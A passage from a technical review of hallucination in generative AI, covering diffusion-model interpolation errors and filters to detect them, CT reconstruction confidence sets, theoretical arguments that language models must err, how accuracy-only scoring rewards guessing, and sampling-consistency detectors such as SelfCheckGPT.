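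They drew 100 million samples from the trained model, and some fell in the gaps between modes, where there were no training points. Such samples became rarer with more training data, with more denoising steps, and when they moved the third mode from 3 to 4. In a two-dimensional version with 25 modes in a square grid, such samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

Because the team had chosen the distribution, they could also calculate its true score. When they ran the same denoising procedure with the true score instead of the network's estimate, it produced no samples between the modes. In this experiment, then, the network's error caused the samples between the modes, not the denoising procedure.

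In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) directly made the learned score smoother by penalising large network weights in one experiment and reducing the training data in another. Both changes put more samples in the gaps.

They also prove a lower bound on the density there when the score is smooth. A simple version starts at a peak, where the score is zero. If the score can change by at most *k* per unit of distance, then at distance *u* it is at most *ku*. Over a distance *d*, the log density can fall by at most *kd*²/2, so the density is at least exp(−*kd*²/2) of its peak value. For the true bell curves, *k* is 400 up to the midpoint, which is at *d* = 0.5, so the bound there is e⁻⁵⁰ of the peak. If the learned score changed only a quarter as fast, the density at the midpoint would be at least e⁻¹²·⁵, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶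 of the peak, which is about 10¹⁶ times too high.

The evidence that the same thing happens in images is weaker. The model generated images with two solid squares, whereas averaging the pixels of an image with a high square and one with a low square would produce two faint squares. Aithal and colleagues suggest that the interpolation happens in the network's activations. In a two-dimensional t-SNE map of those activations, images with two squares lie between those with only a high square and those with only a low one. t-SNE maps can distort distances, so this is only suggestive.

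For a realistic test, the team trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. Some of the hands it generated had missing fingers, and others had six to eight. The team could not repeat the control on these images because the true score of hand photographs has no known formula. Bhosale and colleagues estimated the score error for hands and found that it accounted for 44% of the variation in hallucinations, so other causes may also contribute.

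### Measuring how much the prediction moves

Where the score changes steeply, a small movement of the sample can greatly change the predicted end point. Aithal and colleagues therefore expected the predictions for hallucinated samples to keep moving after those for good samples had settled. At noise level *t*, the predicted final image is

*x̂*₀ = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε̂*) / √*a*ₜ.

The filter collects these predictions over a chosen stretch of denoising steps and calculates their variance,

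*V* = (1/*n*) Σ (*x̂*₀ − *m*)²,

where *n* is the number of predictions and *m* is their mean. For an image, the program can do this for each pixel and average the results. It then discards the image if *V* is above a threshold. This quantity is the *trajectory variance*.

Suppose the last five predictions for one sample are 1.02, 0.98, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00. Their mean is 1.00, the squared deviations add up to 0.001, and *V* is 0.0002. For a second sample the predictions are 1.3, 1.7, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.5. Their mean is 1.5, the squared deviations add up to 0.1, and *V* is 0.02. The second sample, which is moving toward the gap between 1 and 2, has 100 times the variance of the first.

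Storing the predictions during generation adds almost no overhead. The program can also test a finished image by adding noise to it again at several levels and recording the network's prediction at each level.

The team names the choice of steps as the filter's main limitation. For the single numbers, they used the last 15 of 1,000 steps. For the shapes, they used noise levels 850 to 700, because an image's layout has usually settled by level 700. They picked that range after looking at how the predictions developed.

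| Data | Hallucinations removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from three modes | 95% | 98% |
| Points from a grid of 25 modes | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The shapes result comes from 7,500 generated images. For the hands, the team labelled about 130 images themselves, of which 88 showed five fingers and 40 showed missing or extra fingers. With only 40 bad hands, the true removal rate could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%.

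Even on shapes, where the filter works well, it discards a noticeable number of good images. If 5% of images are hallucinated, a batch of 2,000 contains 100 bad images and 1,900 good ones. The filter removes 95 of the bad images and 5% of the good ones, which is also 95, so half of the images it discards are good. The remaining 1,810 images include only five bad ones, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 0.3%. This is a good trade if images are easy to replace and no particular image has to be kept.

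The hands had a much higher error rate, 31%. The filter discards about 32 bad images and 17 good ones, so roughly two thirds of the discards are correct. But eight bad hands remain among the 79 or so images it keeps, an error rate of 10%.

### Training models on their own output

Small error rates matter more if a model's output becomes training data. Aithal and colleagues trained a series of models, each only on images or points generated by the one before. On the grid of 25 modes, stray points between the modes became training examples for the next model, which generated more stray points. By the twentieth generation, the modes had almost merged into one. For the shapes, the share of hallucinated images grew exponentially from 5%.

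The team then generated more samples than they needed in each generation and used the filter to choose which to keep. For both the grid and the shapes, this left fewer hallucinations in every generation than choosing at random. They also tested the filter on handwritten digits, keeping 60,000 of 65,000 generated images each time. For the digits, they measured how far the generated images as a whole had drifted from real ones. The filter slowed this drift but didn't stop it.

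Bhosale and colleagues used a different procedure, and their model improved steadily. They started with 90,000 images of playing cards. In each round they generated 15,000 new images, removed the invalid ones, added the rest to the training set and retrained the model from scratch. The hallucination rate fell from 7.98% in the first round to 1.07% in the sixth. However, they kept the original data throughout, could check validity by comparing each card with standard templates, and had modified the training to make the score less smooth. The result is therefore weak evidence of what trajectory variance could achieve alone.

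### Later tests of trajectory variance

Two other groups found the filter much less effective. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, tested it on five kinds of images. It worked well on hands, but its AUROC was only 0.58 on shapes, 0.60 on handwritten digits, 0.55 on animal faces and 0.53 on human faces, even though the researchers chose the best range of steps for each dataset. Their shapes test differed from the original because they also counted shapes in the wrong column as hallucinations, and 26% of their images were hallucinated.

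Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, discarded the 10% of images with the highest variance. This removed 17.6% of the hallucinated images in the original shapes task and 9.2% of the hallucinated hands. Discarding 10% of the images at random would remove about 10% of the hallucinated ones, so the filter helped little on shapes and not at all on hands. One possible reason is that they generated images in 25 steps, compared with 250 or more in the original image experiments. With 25 steps, a range of 150 out of 1,000 noise levels contains only about four predictions, too few to estimate the variance reliably.

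Another approach tests how small changes affect a sample, rather than tracking how its predictions develop over time. In *RODS*, Tian, Jin and colleagues (2025) shift the noisy image slightly at each step and check whether the score changes abruptly. They report detecting over 70% of hallucinated faces, animals and hands. Sobieski and colleagues repeat the whole generation 32 times from slightly altered starting noise and measure how much the finished images differ. On the four datasets where trajectory variance did badly, this method had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67, a small gain for 32 times the computation.

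Sobieski and colleagues explain the instability using local intrinsic dimension, the number of ways an item can plausibly vary. They argue that when a model has drawn a sixth finger, the number of fingers can vary in that model, which adds a direction of change that real hands lack. Their estimate of this dimension was the best of the three filters on hands, but its AUROC was at most 0.66 on the other four datasets. It flags values that are too high, whereas density filters that use the same dimension flag values that are too low.

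Researchers have also applied the idea beyond still images. *When to Lock Attention* (2026) uses trajectory variance for video, and *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) adapts it to time series. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) examines models that predict how a scene will respond to an action. It found that hallucinations were more likely when the prediction changed a lot between late denoising steps and when runs from different starting noise gave different predictions. Because results on still images are mixed, developers would need to test the signal on their own model and data before relying on it.

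### Sharpening the score

A filter can reject a bad image only after the model has used computation to generate it. If the errors occur because the score is too smooth, making it sharper should prevent some of them.

Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, do this during generation. For single numbers, they replace the learned score *s* with

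*s* − *α* · *s*″,

where *s*″ is the second derivative and *α* is a small constant. Just left of a midpoint the score has a trough, where *s*″ is positive, so the subtraction strengthens the push to the left. Just right of it the score has a peak, where *s*″ is negative, and the push to the right becomes stronger. Near the modes *s*″ is close to zero and little changes. For images they use the Laplacian, which adds up the second derivatives over all pixels, and estimate it from a few random perturbations.

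With the correction, the number of samples between modes, out of 100,000, fell from 250 to 28 in one dimension and from 1,627 to 365 in two. On the shapes, the hallucination rate fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but the share of blank images rose from 1.3% to 5.3%, and the share of good images stayed at 92%. The correction moved samples out of the gaps between modes, but often not towards a valid image. Chandran and colleagues consider it poorly suited to discovery tasks such as inventing proteins, where an uncertain region may contain what the user is looking for.

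Bhosale and colleagues sharpen the score during training by adding a penalty when it changes too slowly. For a standard diffusion model, the penalty cut the hallucination rate from 29.5% to 3.0% on shapes and from 23.3% to 5.2% on hands. The share of chessboards showing an illegal position fell only from 71% to 56%, perhaps because legality depends on the relations among many pieces.

Sharpening everywhere has a drawback because interpolation is often useful. Triaridis and colleagues note that blending two skin tones gives a valid new hand, but blending two finger positions may give the wrong number of fingers. Their method uses a classifier to find the category that the unfinished image most resembles, then steers the image towards it. With categories such as "left palm" and "back of right hand", the method removed 45% of hallucinated hands. It requires someone to choose categories that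 separate harmful blends from useful ones.

Sobieski and colleagues adjust the image late in generation to lower its local intrinsic dimension, a method that requires no categories. This cut the rate of bad hands from 29.3% to 9.0% but increased generation time from 2.8 to 19 seconds. A faster version reached 9.8% in 6.9 seconds. On Stable Diffusion XL, a large text-to-image model, they used a prompt chosen because it often produced bad hands. The rate fell from 77% to 53%, and no single setting worked for every image. In these images, a high dimension could reflect an extra finger or just a richly patterned background.

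### Testing an image against a scanner's measurements

These methods can at best detect whether an image could be real, but a doctor needs to know whether it shows this patient accurately. Suppose a diffusion model reconstructs a chest scan and adds an ordinary-looking nodule to a healthy lung. Many real scans contain nodules, so *q*(*x*) is not negligible and the image is not a hallucination as Aithal and colleagues define it. It still misrepresents the patient, just as the second track misrepresents the Glenfinnan Viaduct. The model's predictions may also settle on the nodule early and stay the same, which would keep the trajectory variance low.

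A measurement of the patient supplies information that the model's own signals lack. A computed tomography (CT) scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and counts the photons that reach each position on a detector. For any candidate image *x*, the expected count at one position is

*λ* = *I*₀ · exp(−*A*),

where *I*₀ is the number of photons sent and *A* is the total absorption along the ray according to *x*. Real counts vary randomly around *λ* in a known way (a Poisson distribution). A program can therefore calculate how probable the observed counts would be if *x* were the true image. An invented nodule would absorb photons that in fact arrived.

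Gätzner and Kirschner (2026), in *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography*, turn this into a test with a guarantee. Let *L*(*x*) be the negative log probability of all the counts so far under image *x*, so that a lower value means a better fit. The test also needs a threshold, which comes from a running prediction contest. Before each new angle, a model reconstructs the image from the earlier angles, and the program calculates the negative log probability of the new counts under that reconstruction. The sum over all angles is *β*. The *confidence set* contains every image with

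*L*(*x*) ≤ *β* + log(1/*δ*).

For *δ* = 0.05, log(1/*δ*) is about 3.0, so the set excludes an image only if the counts are less than one twentieth as probable under that image as under the running predictions.

The true image has at least a 95% chance of staying in the set throughout the scan. To see why, take the probability of the new counts *y* under the prediction, *p̂*(*y*), and divide it by their probability under the true image, *p*(*y*). Since the counts really do follow *p*, the average of this ratio is

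Σ *p*(*y*) · *p̂*(*y*)/*p*(*y*) = Σ *p̂*(*y*) = 1.

The product of these ratios over successive angles starts at 1 and, on average, does not grow. By Ville's inequality, the product therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, and the true image can leave the set only if the product reaches 20.

The guarantee holds for any prediction made before the new counts arrive. A poor reconstruction model only makes *β* larger and the set less selective. Diffusion models gave the smallest sets in the main experiments. Gätzner and Kirschner drew 16 samples from the model at each step and averaged the probabilities of the next counts under those samples.

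Tests of the method used simulated scans of lungs, computer chips and composite materials, with 100 images of each. The true image fell outside the set in no more than 5% of scans, as the method guarantees. Generated images inside the set were closer to the true image than those outside it. At high X-ray doses, the diffusion-based set usually excluded a chip image rotated by just one degree. A set based on a classical reconstruction method could not exclude even images rotated by more than four degrees.

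The guarantee limits how often the test rejects the true image, but not how often it accepts a false one. Early in a scan, many different images fit the counts. After ten angles, for example, there are only 1,280 readings for an image of 16,384 pixels.

Small errors can pass even after a complete scan. At the highest dose, *β* exceeded the true chip image's *L* by about 44,000 on average. If an image were correct except for a speck blocking 1% of the rays at one detector position for each angle, with about 41,000 photons sent to each position, the speck would raise *L* by at most about 400. The image would stay well inside the set. The speck would have to block about 10% of the rays to bring the image near the threshold.

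The guarantee also assumes that the formula for the expected counts describes the scanner correctly. The simulated counts came from the same formula, although at a higher resolution, so the experiments do not test how well the method works when a real scanner deviates from the formula. Gätzner and Kirschner call for further validation before anyone uses the method in medicine.

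## Whether extrapolation and error are unavoidable

Distributional filters can work only if outputs that are less like the training data are more often wrong. In a well-known paper, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that successful neural networks extrapolate almost all the time. This seems to undermine that assumption, because if successful networks almost always extrapolate, extrapolation can't by itself be a warning sign. Other researchers argue that language models cannot avoid hallucinating, however well developers train them. Each claim holds under a particular definition of extrapolation or hallucination, which determines how much the claim matters for detection.

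### Most new images lie outside the convex hull

Balestriero and colleagues use extrapolation in a strict geometric sense. A new point is an interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training points and an extrapolation if it lies outside. If the training points are 0 and 1 on a line, 0.3 is inside the hull because it is a weighted average of them, and 1.1 is outside.

In many dimensions, almost every new point lies outside the convex hull of the existing samples. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian discussed earlier, samples lie about 31.6 units from the centre, but the average of two lies only about 22.4 units out, and the average of 100 about 3.2. Because averaging moves points towards the centre, a new sample in the outer shell is almost never an average of old ones unless there are enormously many of them.

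The paper cites a theorem, which it attributes to Bárány and Füredi (1988), on how many training points are enough for a new point to fall inside their hull. The *N* training points and the new point are all drawn uniformly from a *d*-dimensional ball. As the paper states it, the probability that the new point is inside the hull approaches 1 as *d* grows if *N* is above 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and approaches 0 if *N* is below it. For *d* = 20 the threshold is 2¹⁰/20, or about 51 points. For *d* = 100 it is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³.

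These thresholds are far too low for a single new point. To see why, let the ball have radius 1 and its centre at the origin, and let *y* be a weighted average of the training points *x*₁, …, *x*_N. Then *y*·*y* is the same weighted average of the products *xᵢ*·*y*, so at least one of these products is no smaller than *y*·*y*. Therefore *y* lies in the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to that *xᵢ*. This smaller ball has a radius of at most ½, and so at most 2⁻ᵈ of the volume of the large one. The *N* small balls cover the hull, so the probability that the new point lands in the hull is at most *N*/2ᵈ.

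With 51 points in 20 dimensions, the chance that a new point falls inside their convex hull is at most 0.005%. An even chance requires at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ points, which is about 524,000 for *d* = 20 and 6 × 10²⁹ for *d* = 100. A threshold near 2^(*d*/2) applies instead to how many points one can draw before any of them is likely to fall inside the hull of the others. By the same argument, the chance of this happening with *N* points is at most *N*²/2ᵈ, which stays small until *N* approaches 2^(*d*/2). The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion, because interpolation needs even more data than the theorem as worded suggests.

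Real images do not fill a ball evenly and may occupy a simpler region. Balestriero and colleagues used artificial data to test whether a simpler region reduces the number of training points needed to keep new points inside the hull. They found that this number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. For data on a curve that bends through *d* dimensions, it grew exponentially with *d*, even though one coordinate is enough to locate any point on the curve. For data in a flat four-dimensional slice of a larger space, it did not change when the larger space gained dimensions.

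The researchers also studied how trained networks represent images. ResNet18, an image classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, represents each image by 512 numbers. The researchers chose 10, 20 or 30 of these at random and, using only those, calculated how many test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | Training images | Inside, 10 dimensions | Inside, 20 dimensions | Inside, 30 dimensions |
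|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR photographs | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Adding dimensions can move a test image out of the hull but never into it, because a weighted average of training images in all 512 numbers is also one in any 30 of them. With all 512, practically no ImageNet photograph would therefore be inside. Training the network did not help either. For 20 random mixtures of the raw pixel values, 48% of the ImageNet test images were inside.

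Networks correctly classify many test images outside the hull. But these images come from the same collections as the training images, so the result does not show that networks perform equally well on unfamiliar kinds of data. A CIFAR-10 photograph just outside the hull and an image of a house number far from any CIFAR-10 photograph both count as extrapolation.

An output can be inside the convex hull of the training data and still be wrong. The pixel-by-pixel average of two training photographs is inside the hull by definition, but it looks like a double exposure. Aithal and colleagues' diffusion model generated stray numbers between its modes at 1, 2 and 3. These errors were also inside the hull, so they were interpolations in the strict sense.

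### Fewer dimensions than there appear to be

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts this geometry but argues that it describes the wrong space. A network may represent images with many numbers, only a few of which vary independently.

Suppose a network describes each image by two numbers, *t* and *t*². Training images with *t* = 0 and *t* = 1 are the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). A new image with *t* = 0.5 is the point (0.5, 0.25), which is off the straight line between the training points and so outside their hull. If the network describes each image by *t* alone, the new image is halfway between the other two and inside their hull.

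To look for such a simpler description, Bonnasse-Gahot trained classifiers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs and studied the 128 activations in the layer just before the final decision. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, reduced these to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. The classifier then made its decision from the rebuilt activations. If its accuracy stayed the same, the compressed version had kept the information needed for classification.

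Four to eight numbers were enough to represent each image, and in these compressed spaces the great majority of test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. More accurate networks needed fewer numbers.

The two sets of results are compatible. Most test images are outside the convex hull in the original activations and inside it in the compressed representation, because a nonlinear change of representation can move points across the hull's boundary. Density also depends on the representation, as Le Lan and Dinh showed. The researchers disagree about which representation to use when defining "interpolation", and geometric results cannot resolve that disagreement.

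They agree that hull membership predicts accuracy poorly. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to the training data predicts it better. Networks were more likely to classify a test image correctly the closer it was to training examples, and this pattern was stronger in better networks. The finding supports detectors that measure distance, such as the relative Mahalanobis distance, over any that would check for extrapolation in the strict sense. However, it comes from small classifiers on two image datasets, and neither study tested model-generated outputs.

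### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical argument that errors are unavoidable for language models. It considers arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, where knowing some of them does not help anyone work out the others. In its simplified setting, the training text contains only true statements, with at most one per document, and plausible false statements far outnumber true ones.

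They use an estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing of how much a sample has missed. Suppose a model is trained on ten statements, of which four report one fact, three report another, and the remaining three each report a different fact. The Good–Turing estimate is that 3/10 of future statements will report a fact absent from those ten. The reasoning is that if one of the ten statements is set aside at random, its fact is missing from the other nine exactly when it appeared only once, which has a 3/10 chance.

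The argument also uses a version of calibration that applies to generated text. If a model is calibrated in this sense, the statements that it generates with a probability of one in a million each also have an average probability of one in a million in real text. A calibrated model in the example must therefore give about 30% of its probability to statements that are not in its training data. Nearly all of that 30% goes to false statements, because they far outnumber the true ones and the model cannot distinguish between them.

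Let *M* be the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training statements *n*. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, then with at least 99% probability over possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 · (true statements / false statements) − 7/√*n*.

For example, suppose that 200,000 of a million training statements each report a fact that appears nowhere else in the data, and that there are a million false statements for every true one. Then *M* is 0.2 and the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates in at least 19.3% of its statements. For a model with a miscalibration of 0.15, the minimum falls to 4.3%, and at 0.2 the formula gives no positive minimum.

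A model that only repeats its training text escapes the bound. It never states anything false, but it gives no probability to new facts, so it is badly calibrated and the miscalibration term cancels *M*. Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. Developers usually train a model further after it has learned to predict text, and this *post-training* can reduce hallucinations but worsen calibration. OpenAI reported that post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam, although exam calibration is not quite the kind in the theorem.

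The bound also gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in facts that appear many times. Most published articles appear in several places, such as reference lists and their authors' web pages, so the bound predicts few invented references, but early language models invented many. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as a network's limited capacity to store titles, which a search tool or database could address.

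### Why later training leaves errors in place

If post-training can remove these errors, we need to explain why so many remain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess at hard exam questions. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), covers both the origin of the errors and the tests that reward them.

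On the origin, the team relates generating an answer to judging one. Let *V* be the set of valid answers and *E* the set of plausible wrong ones. Any language model can serve as a judge that accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of wrong answers. The judge's test set is half valid answers, as common as they are in the training text, and half random wrong answers. The theorem is

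error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*,

where *δ* is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the answers it accepts and the probability of those answers in real text. It is a weak measure of miscalibration.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the judge accepts only dates with a probability above 1/364, and therefore rejects them all. This is correct for the wrong dates but incorrect for the true birthday, which makes up half of the test, so the judge's error rate is ½. The judge accepts nothing, so *δ* is zero. The bound on the model's error rate is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.725%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

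Kalai and colleagues extend the earlier bound to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in 100 million training examples appear exactly once, their theorem implies that a calibrated model has a hallucination rate of at least 18%. The bound is close to the best possible, because they describe an efficient way to build a calibrated model whose rate is about 20%.

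Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text does not avoid the problem. A calibrated model learns how often writers answer a question, but the writers may know things that the model does not. People who write about a relative's birthday usually know the date, so a model that imitates them will give a date too.

The team proves that abstaining is never the best choice on the tests under the usual scoring, which gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer. If a right answer instead scores one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention scores zero, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). Answering is then better than abstaining only if *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a penalty of three points.

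The team gave 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA test to four leading models of late 2025 to see how a test's scoring affects the case for reducing hallucinations. They then added a check in which each model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. In the table, the share of wrong answers is the published accuracy minus the published score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

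| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from the fourth, but it lowered the accuracy of all four. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it.

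Kalai and colleagues propose stating a test's scoring rule in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. For the zero penalty, they changed the check so that the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, which is worse than never answering, even though they were given the penalty in the question.

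The experiment shows that scoring can hide the benefit of a method that prevents errors. The claim that accuracy tests keep hallucinations common is plausible but less well supported, because the experiment does not measure how developers choose their methods. Users also rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, as the team acknowledges, so a model that does well with open rubrics may still misjudge when to abstain in ordinary use.

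### A truth that defeats every model on a list

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a third argument, which does not depend on statistics or incentives. The paper defines a formal world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, which some computer program can calculate. In this world, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

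Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list models and questions, then choose the correct answer to the first question so that it differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second so that it differs from the second model's, and so on. In this example, every answer is a number, and the correct answer is one more than the number in bold.

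| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **1** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 3 | 3 | **6** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 2 | 7 |

This method makes every model on the list wrong at least once. It also works for an endless list if a program can generate it, and such a list can include every model at every stage of training. If the method is changed so that the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, each model makes infinitely many errors. The third model, for example, is wrong on question 3 and on every later question.

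The proof defines the correct answers after the models are fixed, so that every model fails. It does not show that every model must also fail on geography or medicine. A table of capital cities can be right about every capital, and a short program can add any two numbers correctly. Both are consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that each model fails for *some* set of correct answers. The theorem also gives no error rate for the questions that people ask.

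Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to real models because the paper's formal world is part of the real one. For real models, though, the result shows only that no computer program can answer every possible question correctly, which is as true of search engines and calculators as of language models. They also define hallucination much more broadly than usual, counting "I don't know" as one whenever the correct answer is something else, even though that reply asserts nothing false.

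### What abstention can and cannot do

A model that is allowed to abstain can avoid all hallucinations by never answering. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research by Kalai and colleagues, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer. Both statements can be true because an abstention is neither a correct answer nor an error.

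A model that abstains to avoid errors may also give up too many good answers. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) uses computability theory to study this trade-off. A standard construction shows that it cannot be eliminated. Suppose a model must predict whether a given computer program will print 0 or 1, and always outputs "0", "1" or "I don't know". Someone can write a program that runs the model on a question about that same program, then prints the opposite of the prediction, or 0 if the model abstains. The question has a correct answer, but the model either gets it wrong or abstains. A model that is never wrong must therefore leave some answerable questions unanswered.

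Such programs are rare in practice, and the more common obstacle is that a model may not detect when it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. In the SimpleQA experiment, for example, Gemini 3 Pro's check removed 19 percentage points of wrong answers but also 10 points of right ones. The best achievable trade-off depends on how well a detector's signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

The statistical argument gives some reason for optimism, because its lower bound on a calibrated model's error rate does not limit how many of those errors a detector can find. If a model has never seen a person's birthday, the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. This distribution has an entropy of about 8.5 bits, and two random draws from it would agree only once in 365 times. The errors that the bound predicts would therefore be confabulations, which are the easiest kind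 to expose by asking again. However, real models may instead favour one date for no good reason, and the bound does not rule that out.

### Far from the data, an output may be a discovery

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026), a paper in the philosophy of science, extends the claim that errors are inevitable to models that generate whole structures, such as molecules. One argument is that no training set can cover every possible case. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and no training set can show the right structure for all of them. The model must fill in the rest, and it will get some of them wrong.

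A large number of possibilities makes errors unavoidable only where the training data leave the rule undetermined or the model fails to learn it. There are infinitely many sums, yet a program that has the rule for addition gets them all right. Kalai and Vempala likewise distinguish arbitrary facts from those that follow rules.

Rathkopf also argues from geometry that real data often form separate clusters or surfaces in a much larger space, and that a model that interpolates between them generates things that do not exist. The diffusion experiments support this for particular networks, but they also show that the error rate depends on the network, since Aithal and colleagues got no samples between modes when they used the true score instead of a learned one. Occasional errors are therefore very likely in practice, but the evidence does not establish a minimum rate.

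Rathkopf's main objection is that Aithal and colleagues' filter, which discards items with a high trajectory variance, is "too conservative" for science. An output between known types may be a mistake, or it may be something real that nobody has yet observed. Researchers who treat every departure from the data as a hallucination will discard some discoveries along with the errors.

An earlier version of his paper described the danger with the term *corrosive hallucination*, meaning an error that is disruptive and hard to anticipate. An extra finger that every viewer notices is not corrosive, whereas a false structure in an unfamiliar molecule could be. The August 2026 version drops the term. It defines a hallucination by three conditions:

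1. The output misrepresents its target, given how people normally interpret outputs of that kind.
2. The misrepresentation is unintended, unlike a deliberate simplification in a scientific model.
3. It comes from the model's generative activity, and not from an error in the training data or the input.

Under this definition, an error is still a hallucination after researchers have learned to recognise it, which makes the concept easier to apply. Whether an error is hard to anticipate depends on what researchers know, so the same output could stop being corrosive once somebody invented a test for it. The third condition makes the definition narrower than common usage, because it excludes popular misconceptions that a model has copied from its training text.

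Aithal and colleagues define a hallucination using *q*, the density of the real data. The earlier version also misread *q* as the density of the model, and the August version corrects this. Under the mistaken reading, the definition would miss obvious hallucinations. For example, six-fingered hands would not count if the model drew them often enough to give them a high density.

This correction weakens Rathkopf's objection but does not remove it. If *q* covers everything that exists, including what nobody has recorded, a real but unknown type of galaxy has a density above zero, so an image of one need not be a hallucination. If *q* covers only what the training data could have contained, the same galaxy may have zero density because no telescope in the survey could detect it. The objection holds for inventions under either reading. A newly designed protein that would fold as predicted is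 absent from nature, so its density is zero under any distribution of existing proteins.

It is less clear how often the filter would discard a discovery. It measures how much a model's predictions move rather than calculating *q*, and the predictions for a valid new structure might settle quickly. Rathkopf gives no example of a discovery that such a filter removed. The published tests cannot supply one, because in the experiments with numbers and shapes the researchers had fixed in advance what was valid, and nothing valid lay between the modes. The filter kept around 95% of good samples, but these were familiar items, so the figure does not show how it would treat valid new ones.

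Rathkopf would judge outputs by what scientists already know about the subject being modelled, rather than by their resemblance to the data. Researchers can use this knowledge to reject some outputs and attach warnings to others, as the developers of the molecular model AlphaFold 3 do with its confidence scores. The generator still makes errors, but the workflow as a whole can be reliable. He accepts that this requires a mature science of the subject and may be impossible without one.

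A filter based on scientific knowledge can also reject discoveries if that knowledge is incomplete. The risk is small for a rule that two atoms cannot occupy the same place, and larger for a rule that a protein must resemble a known family. Rathkopf's argument is therefore a reason to choose rules with good independent support rather than to avoid filters.

Rathkopf also considers an objection based on the work of the philosopher Eamon Duede, who sees AI as a tool for discovery. On this view, a model only generates hypotheses, and scientists use experiments to find out which are true, so the model need not be reliable. Rathkopf replies that scientists already use judgments of reliability to decide which hypotheses to pursue, and that removing errors makes the whole process more reliable.

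How much filtering is worthwhile depends largely on the cost of a test. Suppose it costs $200 to test a generated molecule and a successful one is worth $50,000. Testing an unusual candidate is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.4%, so a filter that discards candidates with a 5% chance would discard molecules worth testing. But a doctor should reject a reconstructed scan that has a 5% chance of being right, because there may be no further test before treatment begins.

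## Comparing repeated answers from one language model

A confabulation tends to change when a user asks again, so many detectors collect several answers to the same prompt and measure how well they agree. Kalai and colleagues tried the smallest version of this check, which compares only two answers.

The first widely used detector of this kind was SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published in 2023 and tested on biographies written by GPT-3. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works even when a provider does not disclose token probabilities. The user generates a main answer and several further answers to the same prompt, and a program compares each sentence of the main answer with each further answer.

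There are several ways to make this comparison. One version measures how similar the wording and meaning are. Another uses a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. With *K* further answers, a sentence's risk score is

(1/*K*) Σ *P*(answer *k* contradicts the sentence).

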